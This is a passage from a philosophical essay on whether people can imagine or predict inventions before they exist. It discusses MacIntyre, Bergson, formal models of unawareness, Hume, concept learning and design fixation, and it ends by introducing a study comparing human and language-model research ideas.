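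Crookes may also have helped to bring about what he described by telling chemists that the problem was worth solving. The Adam Smith Institute's *Future Inventions* makes this point more generally. It accepts Popper's argument but gives more weight to human wishes, since people steer their research towards what they want. It lists welcome inventions, such as tiny robots or bugs that mine copper, trees that mature in a few years, and a low-energy machine for removing salt from seawater.

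Some items on this list are more useful as forecasts than others. Existing desalination machines of the type listed use a lot of energy and clog with sludge, so engineers can start by looking for a better membrane. The mining bugs are closer to a mere wish, like the elixir of life. A forecaster can use wishes to predict where people will look, but whether they find anything depends on physics and chemistry.

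### Describing the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre applied Popper's idea to inventions in *After Virtue* (1981), in a chapter on why the generalisations of social scientists have so little predictive power. He imagined two people talking in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first speaker struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it by describing it.

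The story's argument is that nobody can predict the invention of the wheel without saying what a wheel is, and the first person to say what a wheel is invents it. Anyone who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel has therefore already invented it, so the prediction is false. MacIntyre meant this argument to cover every invention or discovery that depends on a radically new concept. It doesn't cover things that are new only in degree, such as a slightly longer footbridge.

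MacIntyre's argument supports the prediction claim but contradicts the conception claim. At the end of the conversation, two people know what a wheel is, although no wheel exists. If describing the wheel is inventing it, somebody thought of the wheel before there was one. The conversation takes place in the Old Stone Age, which ended more than six thousand years before the earliest good evidence of wheeled vehicles, from about 3500 BC.

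The story is fiction, and a defender of the conception claim might answer that MacIntyre supposes the conversation only to derive a contradiction, so nothing follows about what Stone Age people could think. But the contradiction depends on his premise that the first description of a wheel is its invention. If the premise is true, the wheel was invented in somebody's head or in conversation, before anyone had carved one. To save the conception claim, the defender has to say that somebody made the first wheel without having the idea, perhaps by playing with a slice of log, and that the idea came afterwards. In that case, inventing the wheel was not the same as describing it, and MacIntyre's argument fails.

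So nobody can consistently use the wheel story to show that people cannot think of new things. Someone who already believed that would not need the story, because a person who cannot think of a wheel cannot predict one.

Whether the argument successfully defends the prediction claim depends on what "invent" means. In everyday speech, people often say that someone has invented a machine only once it works. United States patent law separates the two stages, calling the formation of a complete idea "conception" and the making of the device "reduction to practice". An inventor can get a patent without building anything, provided the application explains the device well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. MacIntyre's speaker has only reached conception, so he can still predict without contradiction that somebody will build a working wheel within ten years. He may well get the date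 wrong, but that would be an ordinary forecasting error.

Most people who ask about future technology are asking about that later stage. They already have a description of, say, a fusion power station, and want to know whether and when one will supply cheap electricity. MacIntyre's argument does not apply to their question, because it concerns ideas that nobody has had yet. The argument is hard to dispute for those ideas, since nobody can list them.

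Even there, people can refer to an invention by what it would do. Without inventing the wheel, MacIntyre's speaker might have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. The prediction would have been true, but it would also have been true if people had only ever invented the sledge. A forecaster can make it more specific by adding that the new device will roll rather than slide, then that it will turn about a fixed bar, and so on. By the time the description fits only the wheel, it is nearly detailed enough to build from. MacIntyre is right about predictions this specific, but vaguer ones can be of some use to a person who has loads to move.

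The impossibility also depends on who is predicting. A visitor from a country with carts could tell her friends at home that a people without wheels will soon invent them for themselves. She might have good evidence, such as their use of rollers under heavy stones. She already has the concept of a wheel, so she can predict the invention without having to make it herself. As with Popper's machine and its lamp, the difficulty arises for those who would have to foresee their own ideas, and humanity as a whole has no visitor who already knows what it will invent.

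### Bergson and the play of tomorrow

Henri Bergson had a similar thought decades before MacIntyre but drew a much more radical conclusion from it. A journalist once asked him how he imagined the great dramatic work of tomorrow. He answered that if he could conceive it, he would write it. According to *Bergson on Possibility and Novelty* (Sinclair, 2014), the essay in which Bergson told this story originated in a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1920.

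Bergson and MacIntyre agree up to this point. Anyone who foresaw *Hamlet* in full would have had to compose it, and Bergson wrote that this person would have been Shakespeare. But Bergson also denied that *Hamlet* had been possible before Shakespeare wrote it. He held that once something exists, people project its image into the past and so form the idea that it was possible beforehand. They then imagine that the possibility had been waiting in what he called "some kind of cupboard of possibles".

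Bergson's claim is narrower than it sounds and need not worry engineers. He granted that no insurmountable obstacle had stood in the way of *Hamlet*, and that one may call this absence of obstacles possibility. He thought it trivial, but engineers spend much of their time working out whether something is possible in this sense before they build it. Nothing in Bergson's essay implies that the villagers had to build their footbridge to learn that its beam would hold.

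Machines also differ from plays in that decades can pass between the idea and the thing, and people can study the idea during that time. Bergson wrote that a composer who has the precise and complete idea of a symphony has already created it, which is plausible because only copying and rehearsal remain. But someone with an equally precise and complete idea of a bridge still has to build it. Bergson's examples come mainly from the arts, where there is hardly any delay between the complete idea and the work.

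Bergson traced the illusion he was attacking to manufacturing. People plan a table, build it, and can build many more from the same plan. He thought they then wrongly suppose that life as a whole works this way. So he accepted that plans come before products in manufacturing. He would have added that somebody had to create the first plan and that analysis cannot capture what is creative in an invention, but engineers can accept both points and still do their calculations.

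The main philosophical objection to Bergson's view is that it makes possibility depend on what people can at least vaguely imagine in advance. Sinclair points out that on an older notion, going back to Aristotle, possibility depends on the powers of things. The stone and the sculptor's skill make a statue possible, even if nobody can foresee its form. Uranium nuclei were likewise capable of splitting long before anyone discovered fission. Bergson gave a good reason to think that people can be late in conceiving of something, but no good reason to think that it becomes possible only then.

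Sinclair also questions the argument's assumption that people get their ideas of future events only from past experience and not from a productive imagination. Anyone who assumes this will naturally conclude that a really new thing cannot be represented beforehand. But whether imagination is limited in this way is one of the points in dispute, so the assumption cannot settle it.

Other commentators have tried to repair or limit the theory. Pete Gunter warned against taking the essay at face value because it seems to deny any inherent relation between past and present, and Bergson's major works depend on one. Sinclair thinks this goes slightly too far, since Bergson's criticism of possibility rules out only a relation that someone could conceive in advance. Vladimir Jankélévitch attributed to Bergson an unspoken notion of "organic possibility", which resembles a promise more than a permission.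 Gilles Deleuze replaced the possible with the "virtual", which has to create the forms in which it becomes actual, but Sinclair objects that Bergson himself used "virtual" as a synonym for "possible". Under any of these revisions, a person could still describe a machine before building it.

Bergson's remarks about hindsight are more useful than his theory of possibility. He observed that readers found romantic features in classical literature only after the Romantics had written, and he held that the Romantics had created those features in the older books. Sinclair replies that this confuses the possible with the actual, because features that readers can now find in the old texts are actual features of them. But readers do see old works differently once they know what came next, and the same happens with old drawings of machines. In the 1480s Leonardo da Vinci sketched a large screw of linen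 and wire, meant to rise into the air when turned. It looks like a helicopter to people who have seen helicopters. To decide whether he had thought of one, a historian has to ignore later helicopters and ask what Leonardo wrote about how the screw would work, and whether it could have lifted anything.

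## Formal models of possibilities nobody has thought of

People cannot list ideas that nobody has had yet, but they still have to make decisions that such ideas could upset. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have tried to represent this kind of ignorance mathematically. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, distinguishes it from two milder kinds, risk and ambiguity. Someone facing risk can list everything relevant that might happen and assign each possibility a probability. Someone facing ambiguity has the list but struggles to assign the probabilities. Someone who is unaware of something does not have the full list.

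Ordinary probability theory starts from a full list of possible outcomes. Someone who rolls a die lists six outcomes and divides a total probability of 1 among them. An outcome missing from the list has no probability at all, not even zero. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who presumably considered reaching India, turning back and sinking, but could not have included the discovery of a new continent. If he gave 0.6 to reaching India and 0.4 to failing, those probabilities would already add up to 1, leaving none for a new continent.

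Conditioning, the standard way to learn from evidence, cannot add a missing outcome to the list either. It removes the outcomes that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add up to 1 again. Even if Columbus had listed a new continent with a probability of zero, scaling would have left it at zero.

### Why standard models exclude unawareness

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of states, Ω, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An event is the set of states in which some statement is true. K(E) is the set of states in which a person knows that E is true, U(E) is the set of states in which the person is unaware of E, and ¬E is the set of states outside E. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that a person in such a model cannot be unaware of any event if unawareness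 meets three conditions.

In one of their examples, a man plans a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. Let E be the event that the regulations forbid it. The symbol ⊆ means that every state in the first set is also in the second, ∩ denotes the states that two sets share, and ∅ is the empty set.

- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). If the man is unaware of E, he does not know E, and he does not know that he does not know it.
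- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. He never knows that he is unaware of E, because to know this he would have to have thought of E.
- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If he is unaware of E, he is also unaware of being unaware of E.

The conditions allow him to suspect that he has overlooked something. They only prevent him from knowing that it is the rule about driveways.

Standard models also assume necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that a person always knows whatever is true in every state. The proof then takes one line:

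U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The proof begins with AU introspection, then applies plausibility to the event U(E) instead of to E. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω. By necessitation, the man knows Ω in every state, so ¬K(Ω) is empty. U(E) is therefore empty, and since E could have been any event, he is never unaware of anything.

Giving up necessitation helps very little. If we assume instead that a person who knows one event also knows every event it implies, then anyone who is unaware of a single thing knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues also tried a weaker assumption, that a person who is aware of a statement knows obvious truths about it, such as that it implies itself. Under that assumption, anyone who is unaware of one event is unaware of all of them.

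Some economists had hoped to model unawareness as a failure to notice one's own ignorance. In a story that Dekel and colleagues adapt from Sherlock Holmes, a dog would have barked at a human intruder and a cat would have howled at a dog. The night is silent, so Holmes concludes that there was no intruder. Watson doesn't notice the silence and still thinks there could have been a human intruder, a dog or neither. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it, so he seems unaware of the possibility. But he is unaware of it only in the state with no intruder, and in every state he knows that he does not know that there was no intruder. In the model, he is therefore aware of the no-intruder state, which is the same event as his being unaware of a human intruder. This means he is aware of his possible unawareness of a human intruder, which makes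 no sense.

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that the states serve both as the economist's descriptions of the world and as the descriptions that the person in the model reasons with. Someone who reasons with a complete set of descriptions has not overlooked anything. The theorem is about a class of models, so it gives no support to the conception claim, and people do overlook things and think of them later.

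### Models with smaller vocabularies

In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) repaired the model by replacing its single set of states with several, some of which can describe more than others. They illustrate this with the owner of a firm and a possible buyer. In Schipper's version, the firm is worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit might lower this by $20 but has never thought of an innovation that might raise it by $20. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit.

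The model has four sets of states. The richest contains four states, because the lawsuit and the innovation can each happen or not. Two other sets have two states each, one covering only the lawsuit and the other only the innovation. The poorest has a single state that covers neither. Every state has a counterpart in each poorer set that leaves out whatever that set doesn't cover. Whatever happens, the owner considers only the states in the lawsuit set, and the buyer considers only those in the innovation set.

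In each state, a statement can now be true, false or impossible to express. "Not E" covers only the states in which E can be expressed and is false, so it no longer covers everything outside E. In the proof, ¬K(U(E)) used to be the set of all states, which everybody knows. It is now the set of states in which E can be expressed. A person who is unaware of E does not know that set, because he considers only states outside it. The chain therefore ends with U(E) itself instead of the empty set, so a person can be unaware of E.

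Under standard theorems, fully rational people would not trade purely because they have different information, since each would learn something from the other's willingness to trade. Heifetz and colleagues show that the repaired model also allows such a trade when the two people are unaware of different things. The owner thinks a share is worth $100 or $80, and the buyer thinks $100 or $120, so both have reason to trade at $100.

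However, an economist who writes down this model has to include both the lawsuit and the innovation in the richest set. She can use the model to represent other people's unawareness, or her own in the past, but she can't include possibilities she is overlooking now.

Some philosophers doubt that the theorem made such a repair necessary. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may fail for one of them but can represent the other two. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, escapes the theorem by slightly weakening one of its axioms. He also objects to Heifetz and colleagues' definition of unawareness as not knowing something and not knowing that one does not know it. An investor might wrongly believe he knows that a fraudulent firm is profitable. He doesn't know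 that it is profitable, because it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. The definition therefore makes him unaware of the firm's profitability, although he is thinking about it and probably overlooked the type of fraud instead.

### Adding "something else" to the list

A simpler way to deal with an incomplete list is to add an item for "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reproduces a 1962 exchange in which the statistician George Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Leonard Savage replied that a list can always be completed by adding "something else". He gave the example of the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. A list of every possible temperature would leave out the possibility that californium might turn straight into vapour or soften gradually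 like glass.

Barnard asked what the probability was that a penny would come up heads given "something else". Nobody can say, and this matters as soon as anyone tosses the penny. Suppose a statistician gives 0.4 to the hypothesis that a penny is fair, 0.4 to the hypothesis that it has two heads, and 0.2 to something else. It comes up heads. Let x be the unknown probability of heads under "something else". The probability that the penny is fair is now

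(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2x) = 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2x)

This is a third if x is 0 and a quarter if x is 1. The statistician can still say that a two-headed penny is twice as likely as a fair one, because x cancels out of that comparison. So with an incomplete list, she can compare the hypotheses she has thought of, but she can't say exactly how probable any of them is.

Dennis Lindley, another statistician in the discussion, was content with this. He regarded every probability as conditional on nobody having thought of anything new, and would add a new hypothesis when somebody did. Until then he would set aside a small probability, ε, for whatever nobody had thought of. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1, and remarked that "choice of letter has an emotional significance". He had a point, since calling a probability ε makes it look small without giving any reason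 to think it is.

For this reason many philosophers reject the catch-all, but de Canson (2024) defends it in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. Someone who has never heard of short stories might wonder whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems. On de Canson's view, this person's possibilities already include "neither a novel nor poems", and learning about short stories splits that possibility into finer ones without adding anything from outside. This seems to describe correctly how people can allow for possibilities they haven't thought of, but it doesn't show that this person had already thought of short stories.

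### Unconceived alternatives in science

A dispute about science centres on the size of the catch-all. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, but they can only rule out rivals that somebody has thought of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of an alternative that fitted their evidence about as well and that later scientists adopted. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and concluded that today's fundamental theories probably have unconceived rivals too. The search for Vulcan is a possible example, because the astronomers of 1859 could not compare an unseen planet with general relativity, which nobody had thought of yet.

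*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* expresses the argument in terms of the catch-all, the hypothesis that the true theory is one nobody has proposed. Suppose scientists give each of five theories a probability of 0.1 and the catch-all 0.5, then rule out four of the theories with evidence that fits the fifth and the catch-all equally well. The surviving theory's probability rises only to 0.1/0.6, or about 17 per cent. If they had given the catch-all 0.05 and each theory 0.19, it would have risen to 0.19/0.24, or about 79 per cent. The same evidence therefore justifies very different degrees of confidence depending on the catch-all's initial probability, which nobody knows how to choose.

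The main reply is that a new theory usually replaces only part of an old one. General relativity gives nearly the same orbits as Newton's theory for most of the planets, so an astronomer who relied on Newton only to calculate those orbits made only small errors. The weakness of this reply is that it relies on hindsight to identify which parts were worth trusting. It is more convincing for engineers, who rely on relationships they have measured directly. A new theory of matter might explain differently why steel bends, but it would not weaken the villagers' beam.

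Others question Stanford's examples. *Should a historically motivated anti-realist be a Stanfordite?* (2019) points out that somebody had already conceived the successor to some discarded theories. For example, Aristarchus proposed that the earth goes round the sun about eighteen centuries before Copernicus. Scientists rejected or ignored the alternative in these cases, which is still a reason for caution about accepted theories but is not evidence that scientists fail to think of alternatives. Even if all of Stanford's examples held up, his argument would not support the conception claim, because somebody eventually thought of the alternative in each of them.

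### Making room for a new outcome

Once somebody does think of a new possibility, the old probabilities have to change to make room for it. Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for this, which they call reverse Bayesianism. The new outcome takes its probability from the old ones in proportion to what they had, so that their ratios stay the same. If A and B are old outcomes, and P and P⁺ are the probabilities before and after, then

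P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose Columbus gave a probability of 0.6 to reaching India and 0.4 to failure, and a sailor then persuaded him to give 0.2 to finding an unknown continent. The old outcomes now share the remaining 0.8, so India falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and failure to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which keeps their ratio at three to two. If he later ruled out the continent, ordinary conditioning would divide both numbers by 0.8 and restore 0.6 and 0.4. The rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because it does the opposite of this conditioning.

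In Karni and Vierø's model, a state specifies which consequence each action would lead to. Two actions and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, and discovering a third action instead raises it to 2³ = 8. The controlled nuclear chain reaction of 1942 was a new action, because people already knew about electricity and explosions but not about this way of producing them.

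People can also know about an action and a consequence without thinking that one could lead to the other. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the fever, so they could have seen the danger without a new concept, given a reason to connect the two.

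Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, accept that the rule works in the cases it was designed for but deny that rationality always requires it. They describe a person who wonders whether tonight's film will be in French or German, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy, and who then realises that it might be a drama. An extension of their example shows how the ratios might change. Suppose the person first gave German a probability of 0.6 and French 0.4, now gives a drama 0.2, and believes that this cinema's dramas are always French. German falls to 0.48, while French gets 0.32 from thrillers and comedies and 0.2 from dramas, a total of 0.52. French is now more likely than German, although the person has not been irrational.

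A defender can correctly answer that the rule still holds for thrillers and comedies, where the ratio remains 0.48 to 0.32. But someone then has to decide which descriptions of the outcomes the rule covers. Steele and Stefánsson argue that there is no general way to do this, because thinking of a new possibility can change how a person understands the old ones. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) answers similar counterexamples by having a person revise the set of possibilities first and only then assign probabilities to the new ones. This makes the rule easier to defend, but most of the difficult work must be done before anyone can use it. The rule also gives no reason to assign the new outcome a probability of 0.2 rather than 0.02.

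### Estimating how often something new turns up

Sometimes past observations can supply that number. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a method during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

n₁ / N

where N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. If a naturalist has trapped 1,000 moths, and 60 of the species appear only once among them, the chance that the next moth will belong to a species she has not yet caught is about 60/1,000, or 6 per cent.

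To see why this works, she could set aside each moth in turn and check whether its species occurs among the other 999. She would find no match for 60 of the 1,000 moths, so each of those 60 would have been new to her if she had caught it last. She doesn't need to know what the missing species look like or how many there are, but she has to assume that the next moth comes from the same population, that she will trap it in the same way, and that one catch does not affect another.

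Inventions break these assumptions. Inventing the transistor made many other devices possible, whereas catching a moth does not create new species of moth. Inventors also read one another's work and compete for the same prizes, so their results are far from independent. The estimate also depends on an arbitrary choice of how to sort inventions into kinds. A patent has to describe something new, so if each patented invention counts as its own kind, every kind has occurred once and the estimate is 100 per cent. If the kinds are broad headings such as vehicles and medicines, nearly all have occurred thousands of times and the estimate is close to zero. The method suits a long record of similar events, such as faults in a fleet of identical lifts, much better than the history of technology.

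### The adjacent possible

A better model of invention has to let each new thing make others possible. The biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced the term "adjacent possible" for the set of things that can be made in one step from what already exists. This set grows quickly. Ten components form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. If a device may use two or more different components, ten components allow 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 combinations. The eleventh can join any of the 1,023 selections of one or more old components, so it more than doubles the total, to 2,036. Most of these combinations are useless, and the count ignores the order and arrangement of the parts.

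Francesca Tria and colleagues (2014) modelled the idea with an urn of coloured balls. At each step, somebody draws a ball at random, records its colour, and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. If the colour had never been drawn before, the person also adds ν + 1 balls, each of a different colour not yet in the urn. Each novelty therefore uses up one undrawn colour and adds ν + 1, a net gain of ν.

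After t draws, with D different colours drawn so far, the urn contains about νD balls of undrawn colours and ρt + (ν + 1)D balls in all, ignoring the few it started with. If ρ is greater than ν, the extra copies eventually make up nearly all of the total, and the chance that the next colour is new is roughly

(ν/ρ) × (D/t)

D therefore grows in proportion to t raised to the power ν/ρ. With ν = 2 and ρ = 4, the power is one half, so it takes four times as many draws to see twice as many colours. Someone who has seen 200 colours in 10,000 draws has about a 1 per cent chance of drawing a new one next. After 40,000 draws and about 400 colours, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. If ν is greater than ρ, new colours keep coming at a steady rate.

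Tria and colleagues found similar patterns of growth in the words of books, edits to Wikipedia, tags on web pages, and songs played online. New items also tended to arrive in clusters, as they do in the model when related colours trigger one another. But a song that is new to a listener already exists, and so do most words that are new to a book. These data are therefore better evidence of how people explore what others have made than of how often they make something unprecedented.

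The adjacent possible limits what people can build next but not what they can describe, as the case of space rockets in 1890 shows. This limit on building may be one reason several inventors often arrive at the same device at about the same time.

In both the urn and the moth trap, people can estimate how often something new will appear without being able to say what it will be. Popper's argument does not rule this out, because the estimate is only a partial forecast. The estimate depends on the future resembling the record in the relevant way, which is doubtful for technologies that differ in kind from everything before them. Where the record is good, the estimate can still guide decisions, such as how much to spend on testing a new bridge for faults nobody has listed.

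## Whether imagination can go beyond what has been seen

The formal models allow for ideas that nobody has had yet, but they do not explain how people come to have them. A common view, best known from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, is that people can imagine only what they have already perceived or rearrangements of it. Hume still thought that people easily conceive of things nobody has seen, although his view can seem to support the conception claim.

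### Hume on copying and combining

Hume, in *Of the Origin of our Ideas* (1739), distinguished impressions from ideas. A person has an impression when seeing red or feeling heat, and an idea when thinking about them later. Some impressions and ideas are complex, such as those of an apple, which combine a colour, a taste and a smell. Others, such as those of a single shade of red, are simple and cannot be divided further. Hume's copy principle is that every simple idea first comes from a simple impression that it resembles.

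Complex ideas need not copy anything. Hume could imagine a city with golden pavements and ruby walls, though he had never seen one. In a later version of the argument (reproduced on the website Luminarium), he held that the mind can combine, rearrange, enlarge or reduce the materials that experience supplies. For example, we think of a golden mountain by joining the idea of gold to the idea of a mountain. "What never was seen, or heard of, may yet be conceived", Hume wrote. The only limit he then set was that the materials must come from experience.

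This limit hardly affects machines. People describe machines by their shapes, sizes, materials and movements, and anyone who has handled a few tools has impressions of all of these. Ten components allow more than a thousand combinations, so a lifetime of impressions allows far more than anyone could work through. A new machine can be a new combination of old ideas, so the copy principle does not support the conception claim.

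The principle does rule out new simple ideas. Hume's examples were that a person born blind has no idea of colour, and that nobody can form a proper idea of the taste of a pineapple without tasting one. Even if Hume was right, people can reason about things they cannot picture. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight as a baby, lectured on optics at Cambridge in Hume's lifetime. He presumably had no idea of red in Hume's sense, but he could explain how a lens bends light. An engineer working on an unbuilt device needs the same kind of knowledge.

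Hume also found an exception to his own principle. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue except one, and someone lays out the others from darkest to lightest. He will notice a gap where two neighbouring shades differ more than the rest. Hume thought most people would agree that the man could supply the missing shade from his own imagination, but he dismissed the case as too unusual to justify changing the principle.

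Hume's missing shade of blue is a less unusual case than he suggested. A musician could also imagine a missing note, and a cook a degree of sweetness. Wherever people can put things in order, they can think of a member of the series that they haven't encountered. But the missing shade is new only in degree, so it doesn't show that people can think of something entirely unlike what they know.

### Fodor's puzzle about new concepts

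Scientists sometimes seem to need more than new combinations. Nobody in the 1890s could have described a nuclear bomb properly, because the concepts it required did not exist yet. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that it is hard to see how anyone could ever learn a really new concept. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, gives his argument in a version by another philosopher, Georges Rey:

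1. All learning consists of confirming hypotheses.
2. People can learn a new concept only by confirming a hypothesis that they have built, by logic, from concepts they already have.
3. Most concepts that a single simple word expresses, such as "dog", cannot be built from other concepts.
4. So nobody can learn these concepts, and people must be born with them.

To learn what "dog" means by testing hypotheses, a child would have to test the hypothesis that it means *dog*, which requires already having the concept.

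This argument is hard to use in support of the conception claim because of its conclusion. If people are born with nearly all their simple concepts, and *piston* is one of them, then people had the concept of a piston thousands of years before anyone made one. The first three steps would support the conception claim only if people could get new concepts in some other way, by encountering the thing itself, and Fodor did not think they could.

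Susan Carey, a psychologist who studies how children acquire concepts, rejects the first two steps. One of her counterexamples is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. A young bunting watches the night sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the point that stays still, which is north. In a planetarium, Stephen Emlen made the sky turn about a different point, and the birds later used that point to set their course. They had learned something without choosing between hypotheses or assembling it from simpler parts.

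People can acquire some concepts easily. According to Carey, someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can immediately form the concept of that kind of animal. Nobody can form the concept of a technology that doesn't exist this way, because there is nothing to see. If seeing an example were the only way to get a new concept, the conception claim would be partly right.

But Carey also describes a slower way, which she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after W. V. Quine. The learner starts with symbols that have little meaning beyond their relations to one another, and gradually gives them more. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) illustrates this with counting. American middle-class children can recite the number words soon after they turn two, but at first "one, two, three, four" means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They learn what "one" means, then "two" some seven to nine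 months later, then "three" and "four". They then notice that each word in the list means one more object than the word before, and apply this to the rest of the list. They now understand "seven" without having built it from concepts that babies have.

Scientists can use the same method without a teacher. Johannes Kepler suspected that the sun gave off something that moved the planets, and he coined the term *vis motrix* for it. He named this force before he had much of a theory, then filled in the details by comparing it with light and magnetism. In Newton's later explanation, the sun's gravity bends the planets' paths away from a straight line, but they need no force to keep them moving.

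Carey finds a similar process in the work of Charles Darwin and of James Clerk Maxwell, who developed the theory of electromagnetism. It took all three men years, and each began with newly discovered phenomena that needed explaining. This suggests that new concepts depend on contact with something real, though the phenomena need not include the technology being imagined. Maxwell started from effects that Michael Faraday and others had found, and his theory implied that radio waves could exist. Heinrich Hertz generated them more than twenty years later.

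In *Innate and Learned*, Rey objects that bootstrapping can bring a concept into use only if the mind already had the power to express it. Carey replies that this is trivially true, because anyone who ends up with a concept must have had the potential to acquire it. They disagree about what people have at birth, but neither view implies that a machine must exist before anyone can think of it.

Bootstrapping often fails, though. Carey reports that half of the American students who take the SAT, a university entrance exam, do not understand fractions and decimals, despite years of lessons. Working out a new concept alone is harder than being taught one, which may help explain why people so often miss ideas that look obvious afterwards.

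### Animals from another planet

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked college students to imagine and draw animals that might live on another planet. Most of the drawings had features typical of animals on Earth, such as matching left and right sides, sense organs and limbs. Students who were told that the creature had feathers were more likely to give it wings and a beak. Ward called this structured imagination, meaning that people rely on what they know about a category when they invent a new member of it.

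In 2002 Ward, Patterson and colleagues studied which known examples people rely on when they imagine something new. The best predictor was how readily an example came to mind, ahead of ratings of how typical or familiar it was. This suggests that people start from the first example they think of, which is a much weaker limit than being unable to think of anything else.

The results understate what people can imagine, partly because of the task. Students were asked to draw an animal, and one who drew a cloud of gas with no senses or limbs might reasonably have worried that it would not count. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* makes the related criticism that such tasks bring familiar examples to mind, and its experimenters used abstract shapes instead.

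Copying Earth animals may also be good reasoning. On any planet, a creature that has to find and reach food would benefit from senses and some way to move, so a biologist might defend many of the students' choices.

Finally, most but not all of the students drew Earth-like animals, so the result doesn't support a claim about everyone. Ward and two colleagues later found that people produced more original creatures when they first thought about living things in abstract terms, such as what any animal would need to survive, than when they started from particular Earth animals.

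### Engineers who copied the flaws

Engineers have more reason than students drawing aliens to get their designs right. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith tested whether an example would limit their ideas. They called this effect design fixation and defined it as "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what designers produce (quoted in *Where next for fixation*, 2017). Student designers worked alone on a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that would not spill.

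Everyone received the same written problem, but some also received a drawing of an existing solution. According to *Design fixation*, the experimenters presented the drawing as a guide to the format they wanted, then asked for as many solutions as possible. The participants included final-year students and practising mechanical engineers. For the measuring cup problem, 15 students worked without the example and 16 with it, according to 导图社区's *Design fixation*, an unsigned set of study notes and so a weak source.

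The people who had seen an example used its features more often, including its flaws. This was clearest with the coffee cup, where the instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces but the example had both. People who had seen the example put them into their own designs more often than people who had not. Ward and colleagues mention similar copying in college students who were inventing toys and extraterrestrial animals, even when the experimenters had told them not to copy.

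Later experiments have given less consistent results. In 1996, Terry Purcell and John Gero compared two groups of design students and found this kind of copying among mechanical engineers but much less among industrial designers. They also compared pictures with written instructions, but did not discuss in detail whether the two had different effects. *Idea fixation in design* takes up that question because designers get so much of their information from pictures.

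Copying can also be explained without blind adherence. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* asks whether people unknowingly conform to the example, or whether the example simply changes the odds that a given idea will turn up. To see how the second explanation could work, suppose each designer can recall ten kinds of bicycle rack and lists four at random. If only half of the designers know about racks with suction cups, these will appear in 20 per cent of the lists. If the example puts suction cups among everyone's ten, they will appear in 40 per cent, twice as many, although nobody has become less able to think of anything else. This cannot fully explain the coffee cups, since a designer who had merely learned of one more option should still have noticed that the instructions ruled it out.

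Researchers have tried to reduce the effect, with mixed success. *To copy or not to copy* describes experiments in which people were warned about an example's flaws before they started. Some experimenters found that warnings helped, but others, including Jansson and Smith, found that people still copied the features they had been told to avoid. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods*, gave three of the original problems to 12 teams of master's students. They taught the teams about fixation and also used creativity methods. They reported an improvement, but the result needs repeating because the study had only 12 teams.

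Design fixation may even be a reason to start early. Once a first version of a device exists, later designers tend to copy it, including its flaws. People who think about the device before then have no first version to copy. They can still copy older devices, as the builders of early railway carriages did when they essentially put stagecoach bodies on rails. But the experiments give no reason to expect designers to think more freely after the first version appears.

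### Scores before and after the work

Having an idea is easier than judging whether it is good. Chenglei Si and two colleagues at Stanford University ran two experiments to compare research ideas from people with ideas from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Together, the experiments also measure how much experts can tell about a research project before anyone has done it.

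In the first experiment, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) asked 49 researchers to write one idea each about prompting, which means finding better ways to word or organise requests to a language model. The researchers chose from seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving answers in mathematics. A language model produced 4,000 rough ideas for each topic. About 95 per cent of these were duplicates, and the model ranked the rest in a tournament that compared them in pairs.

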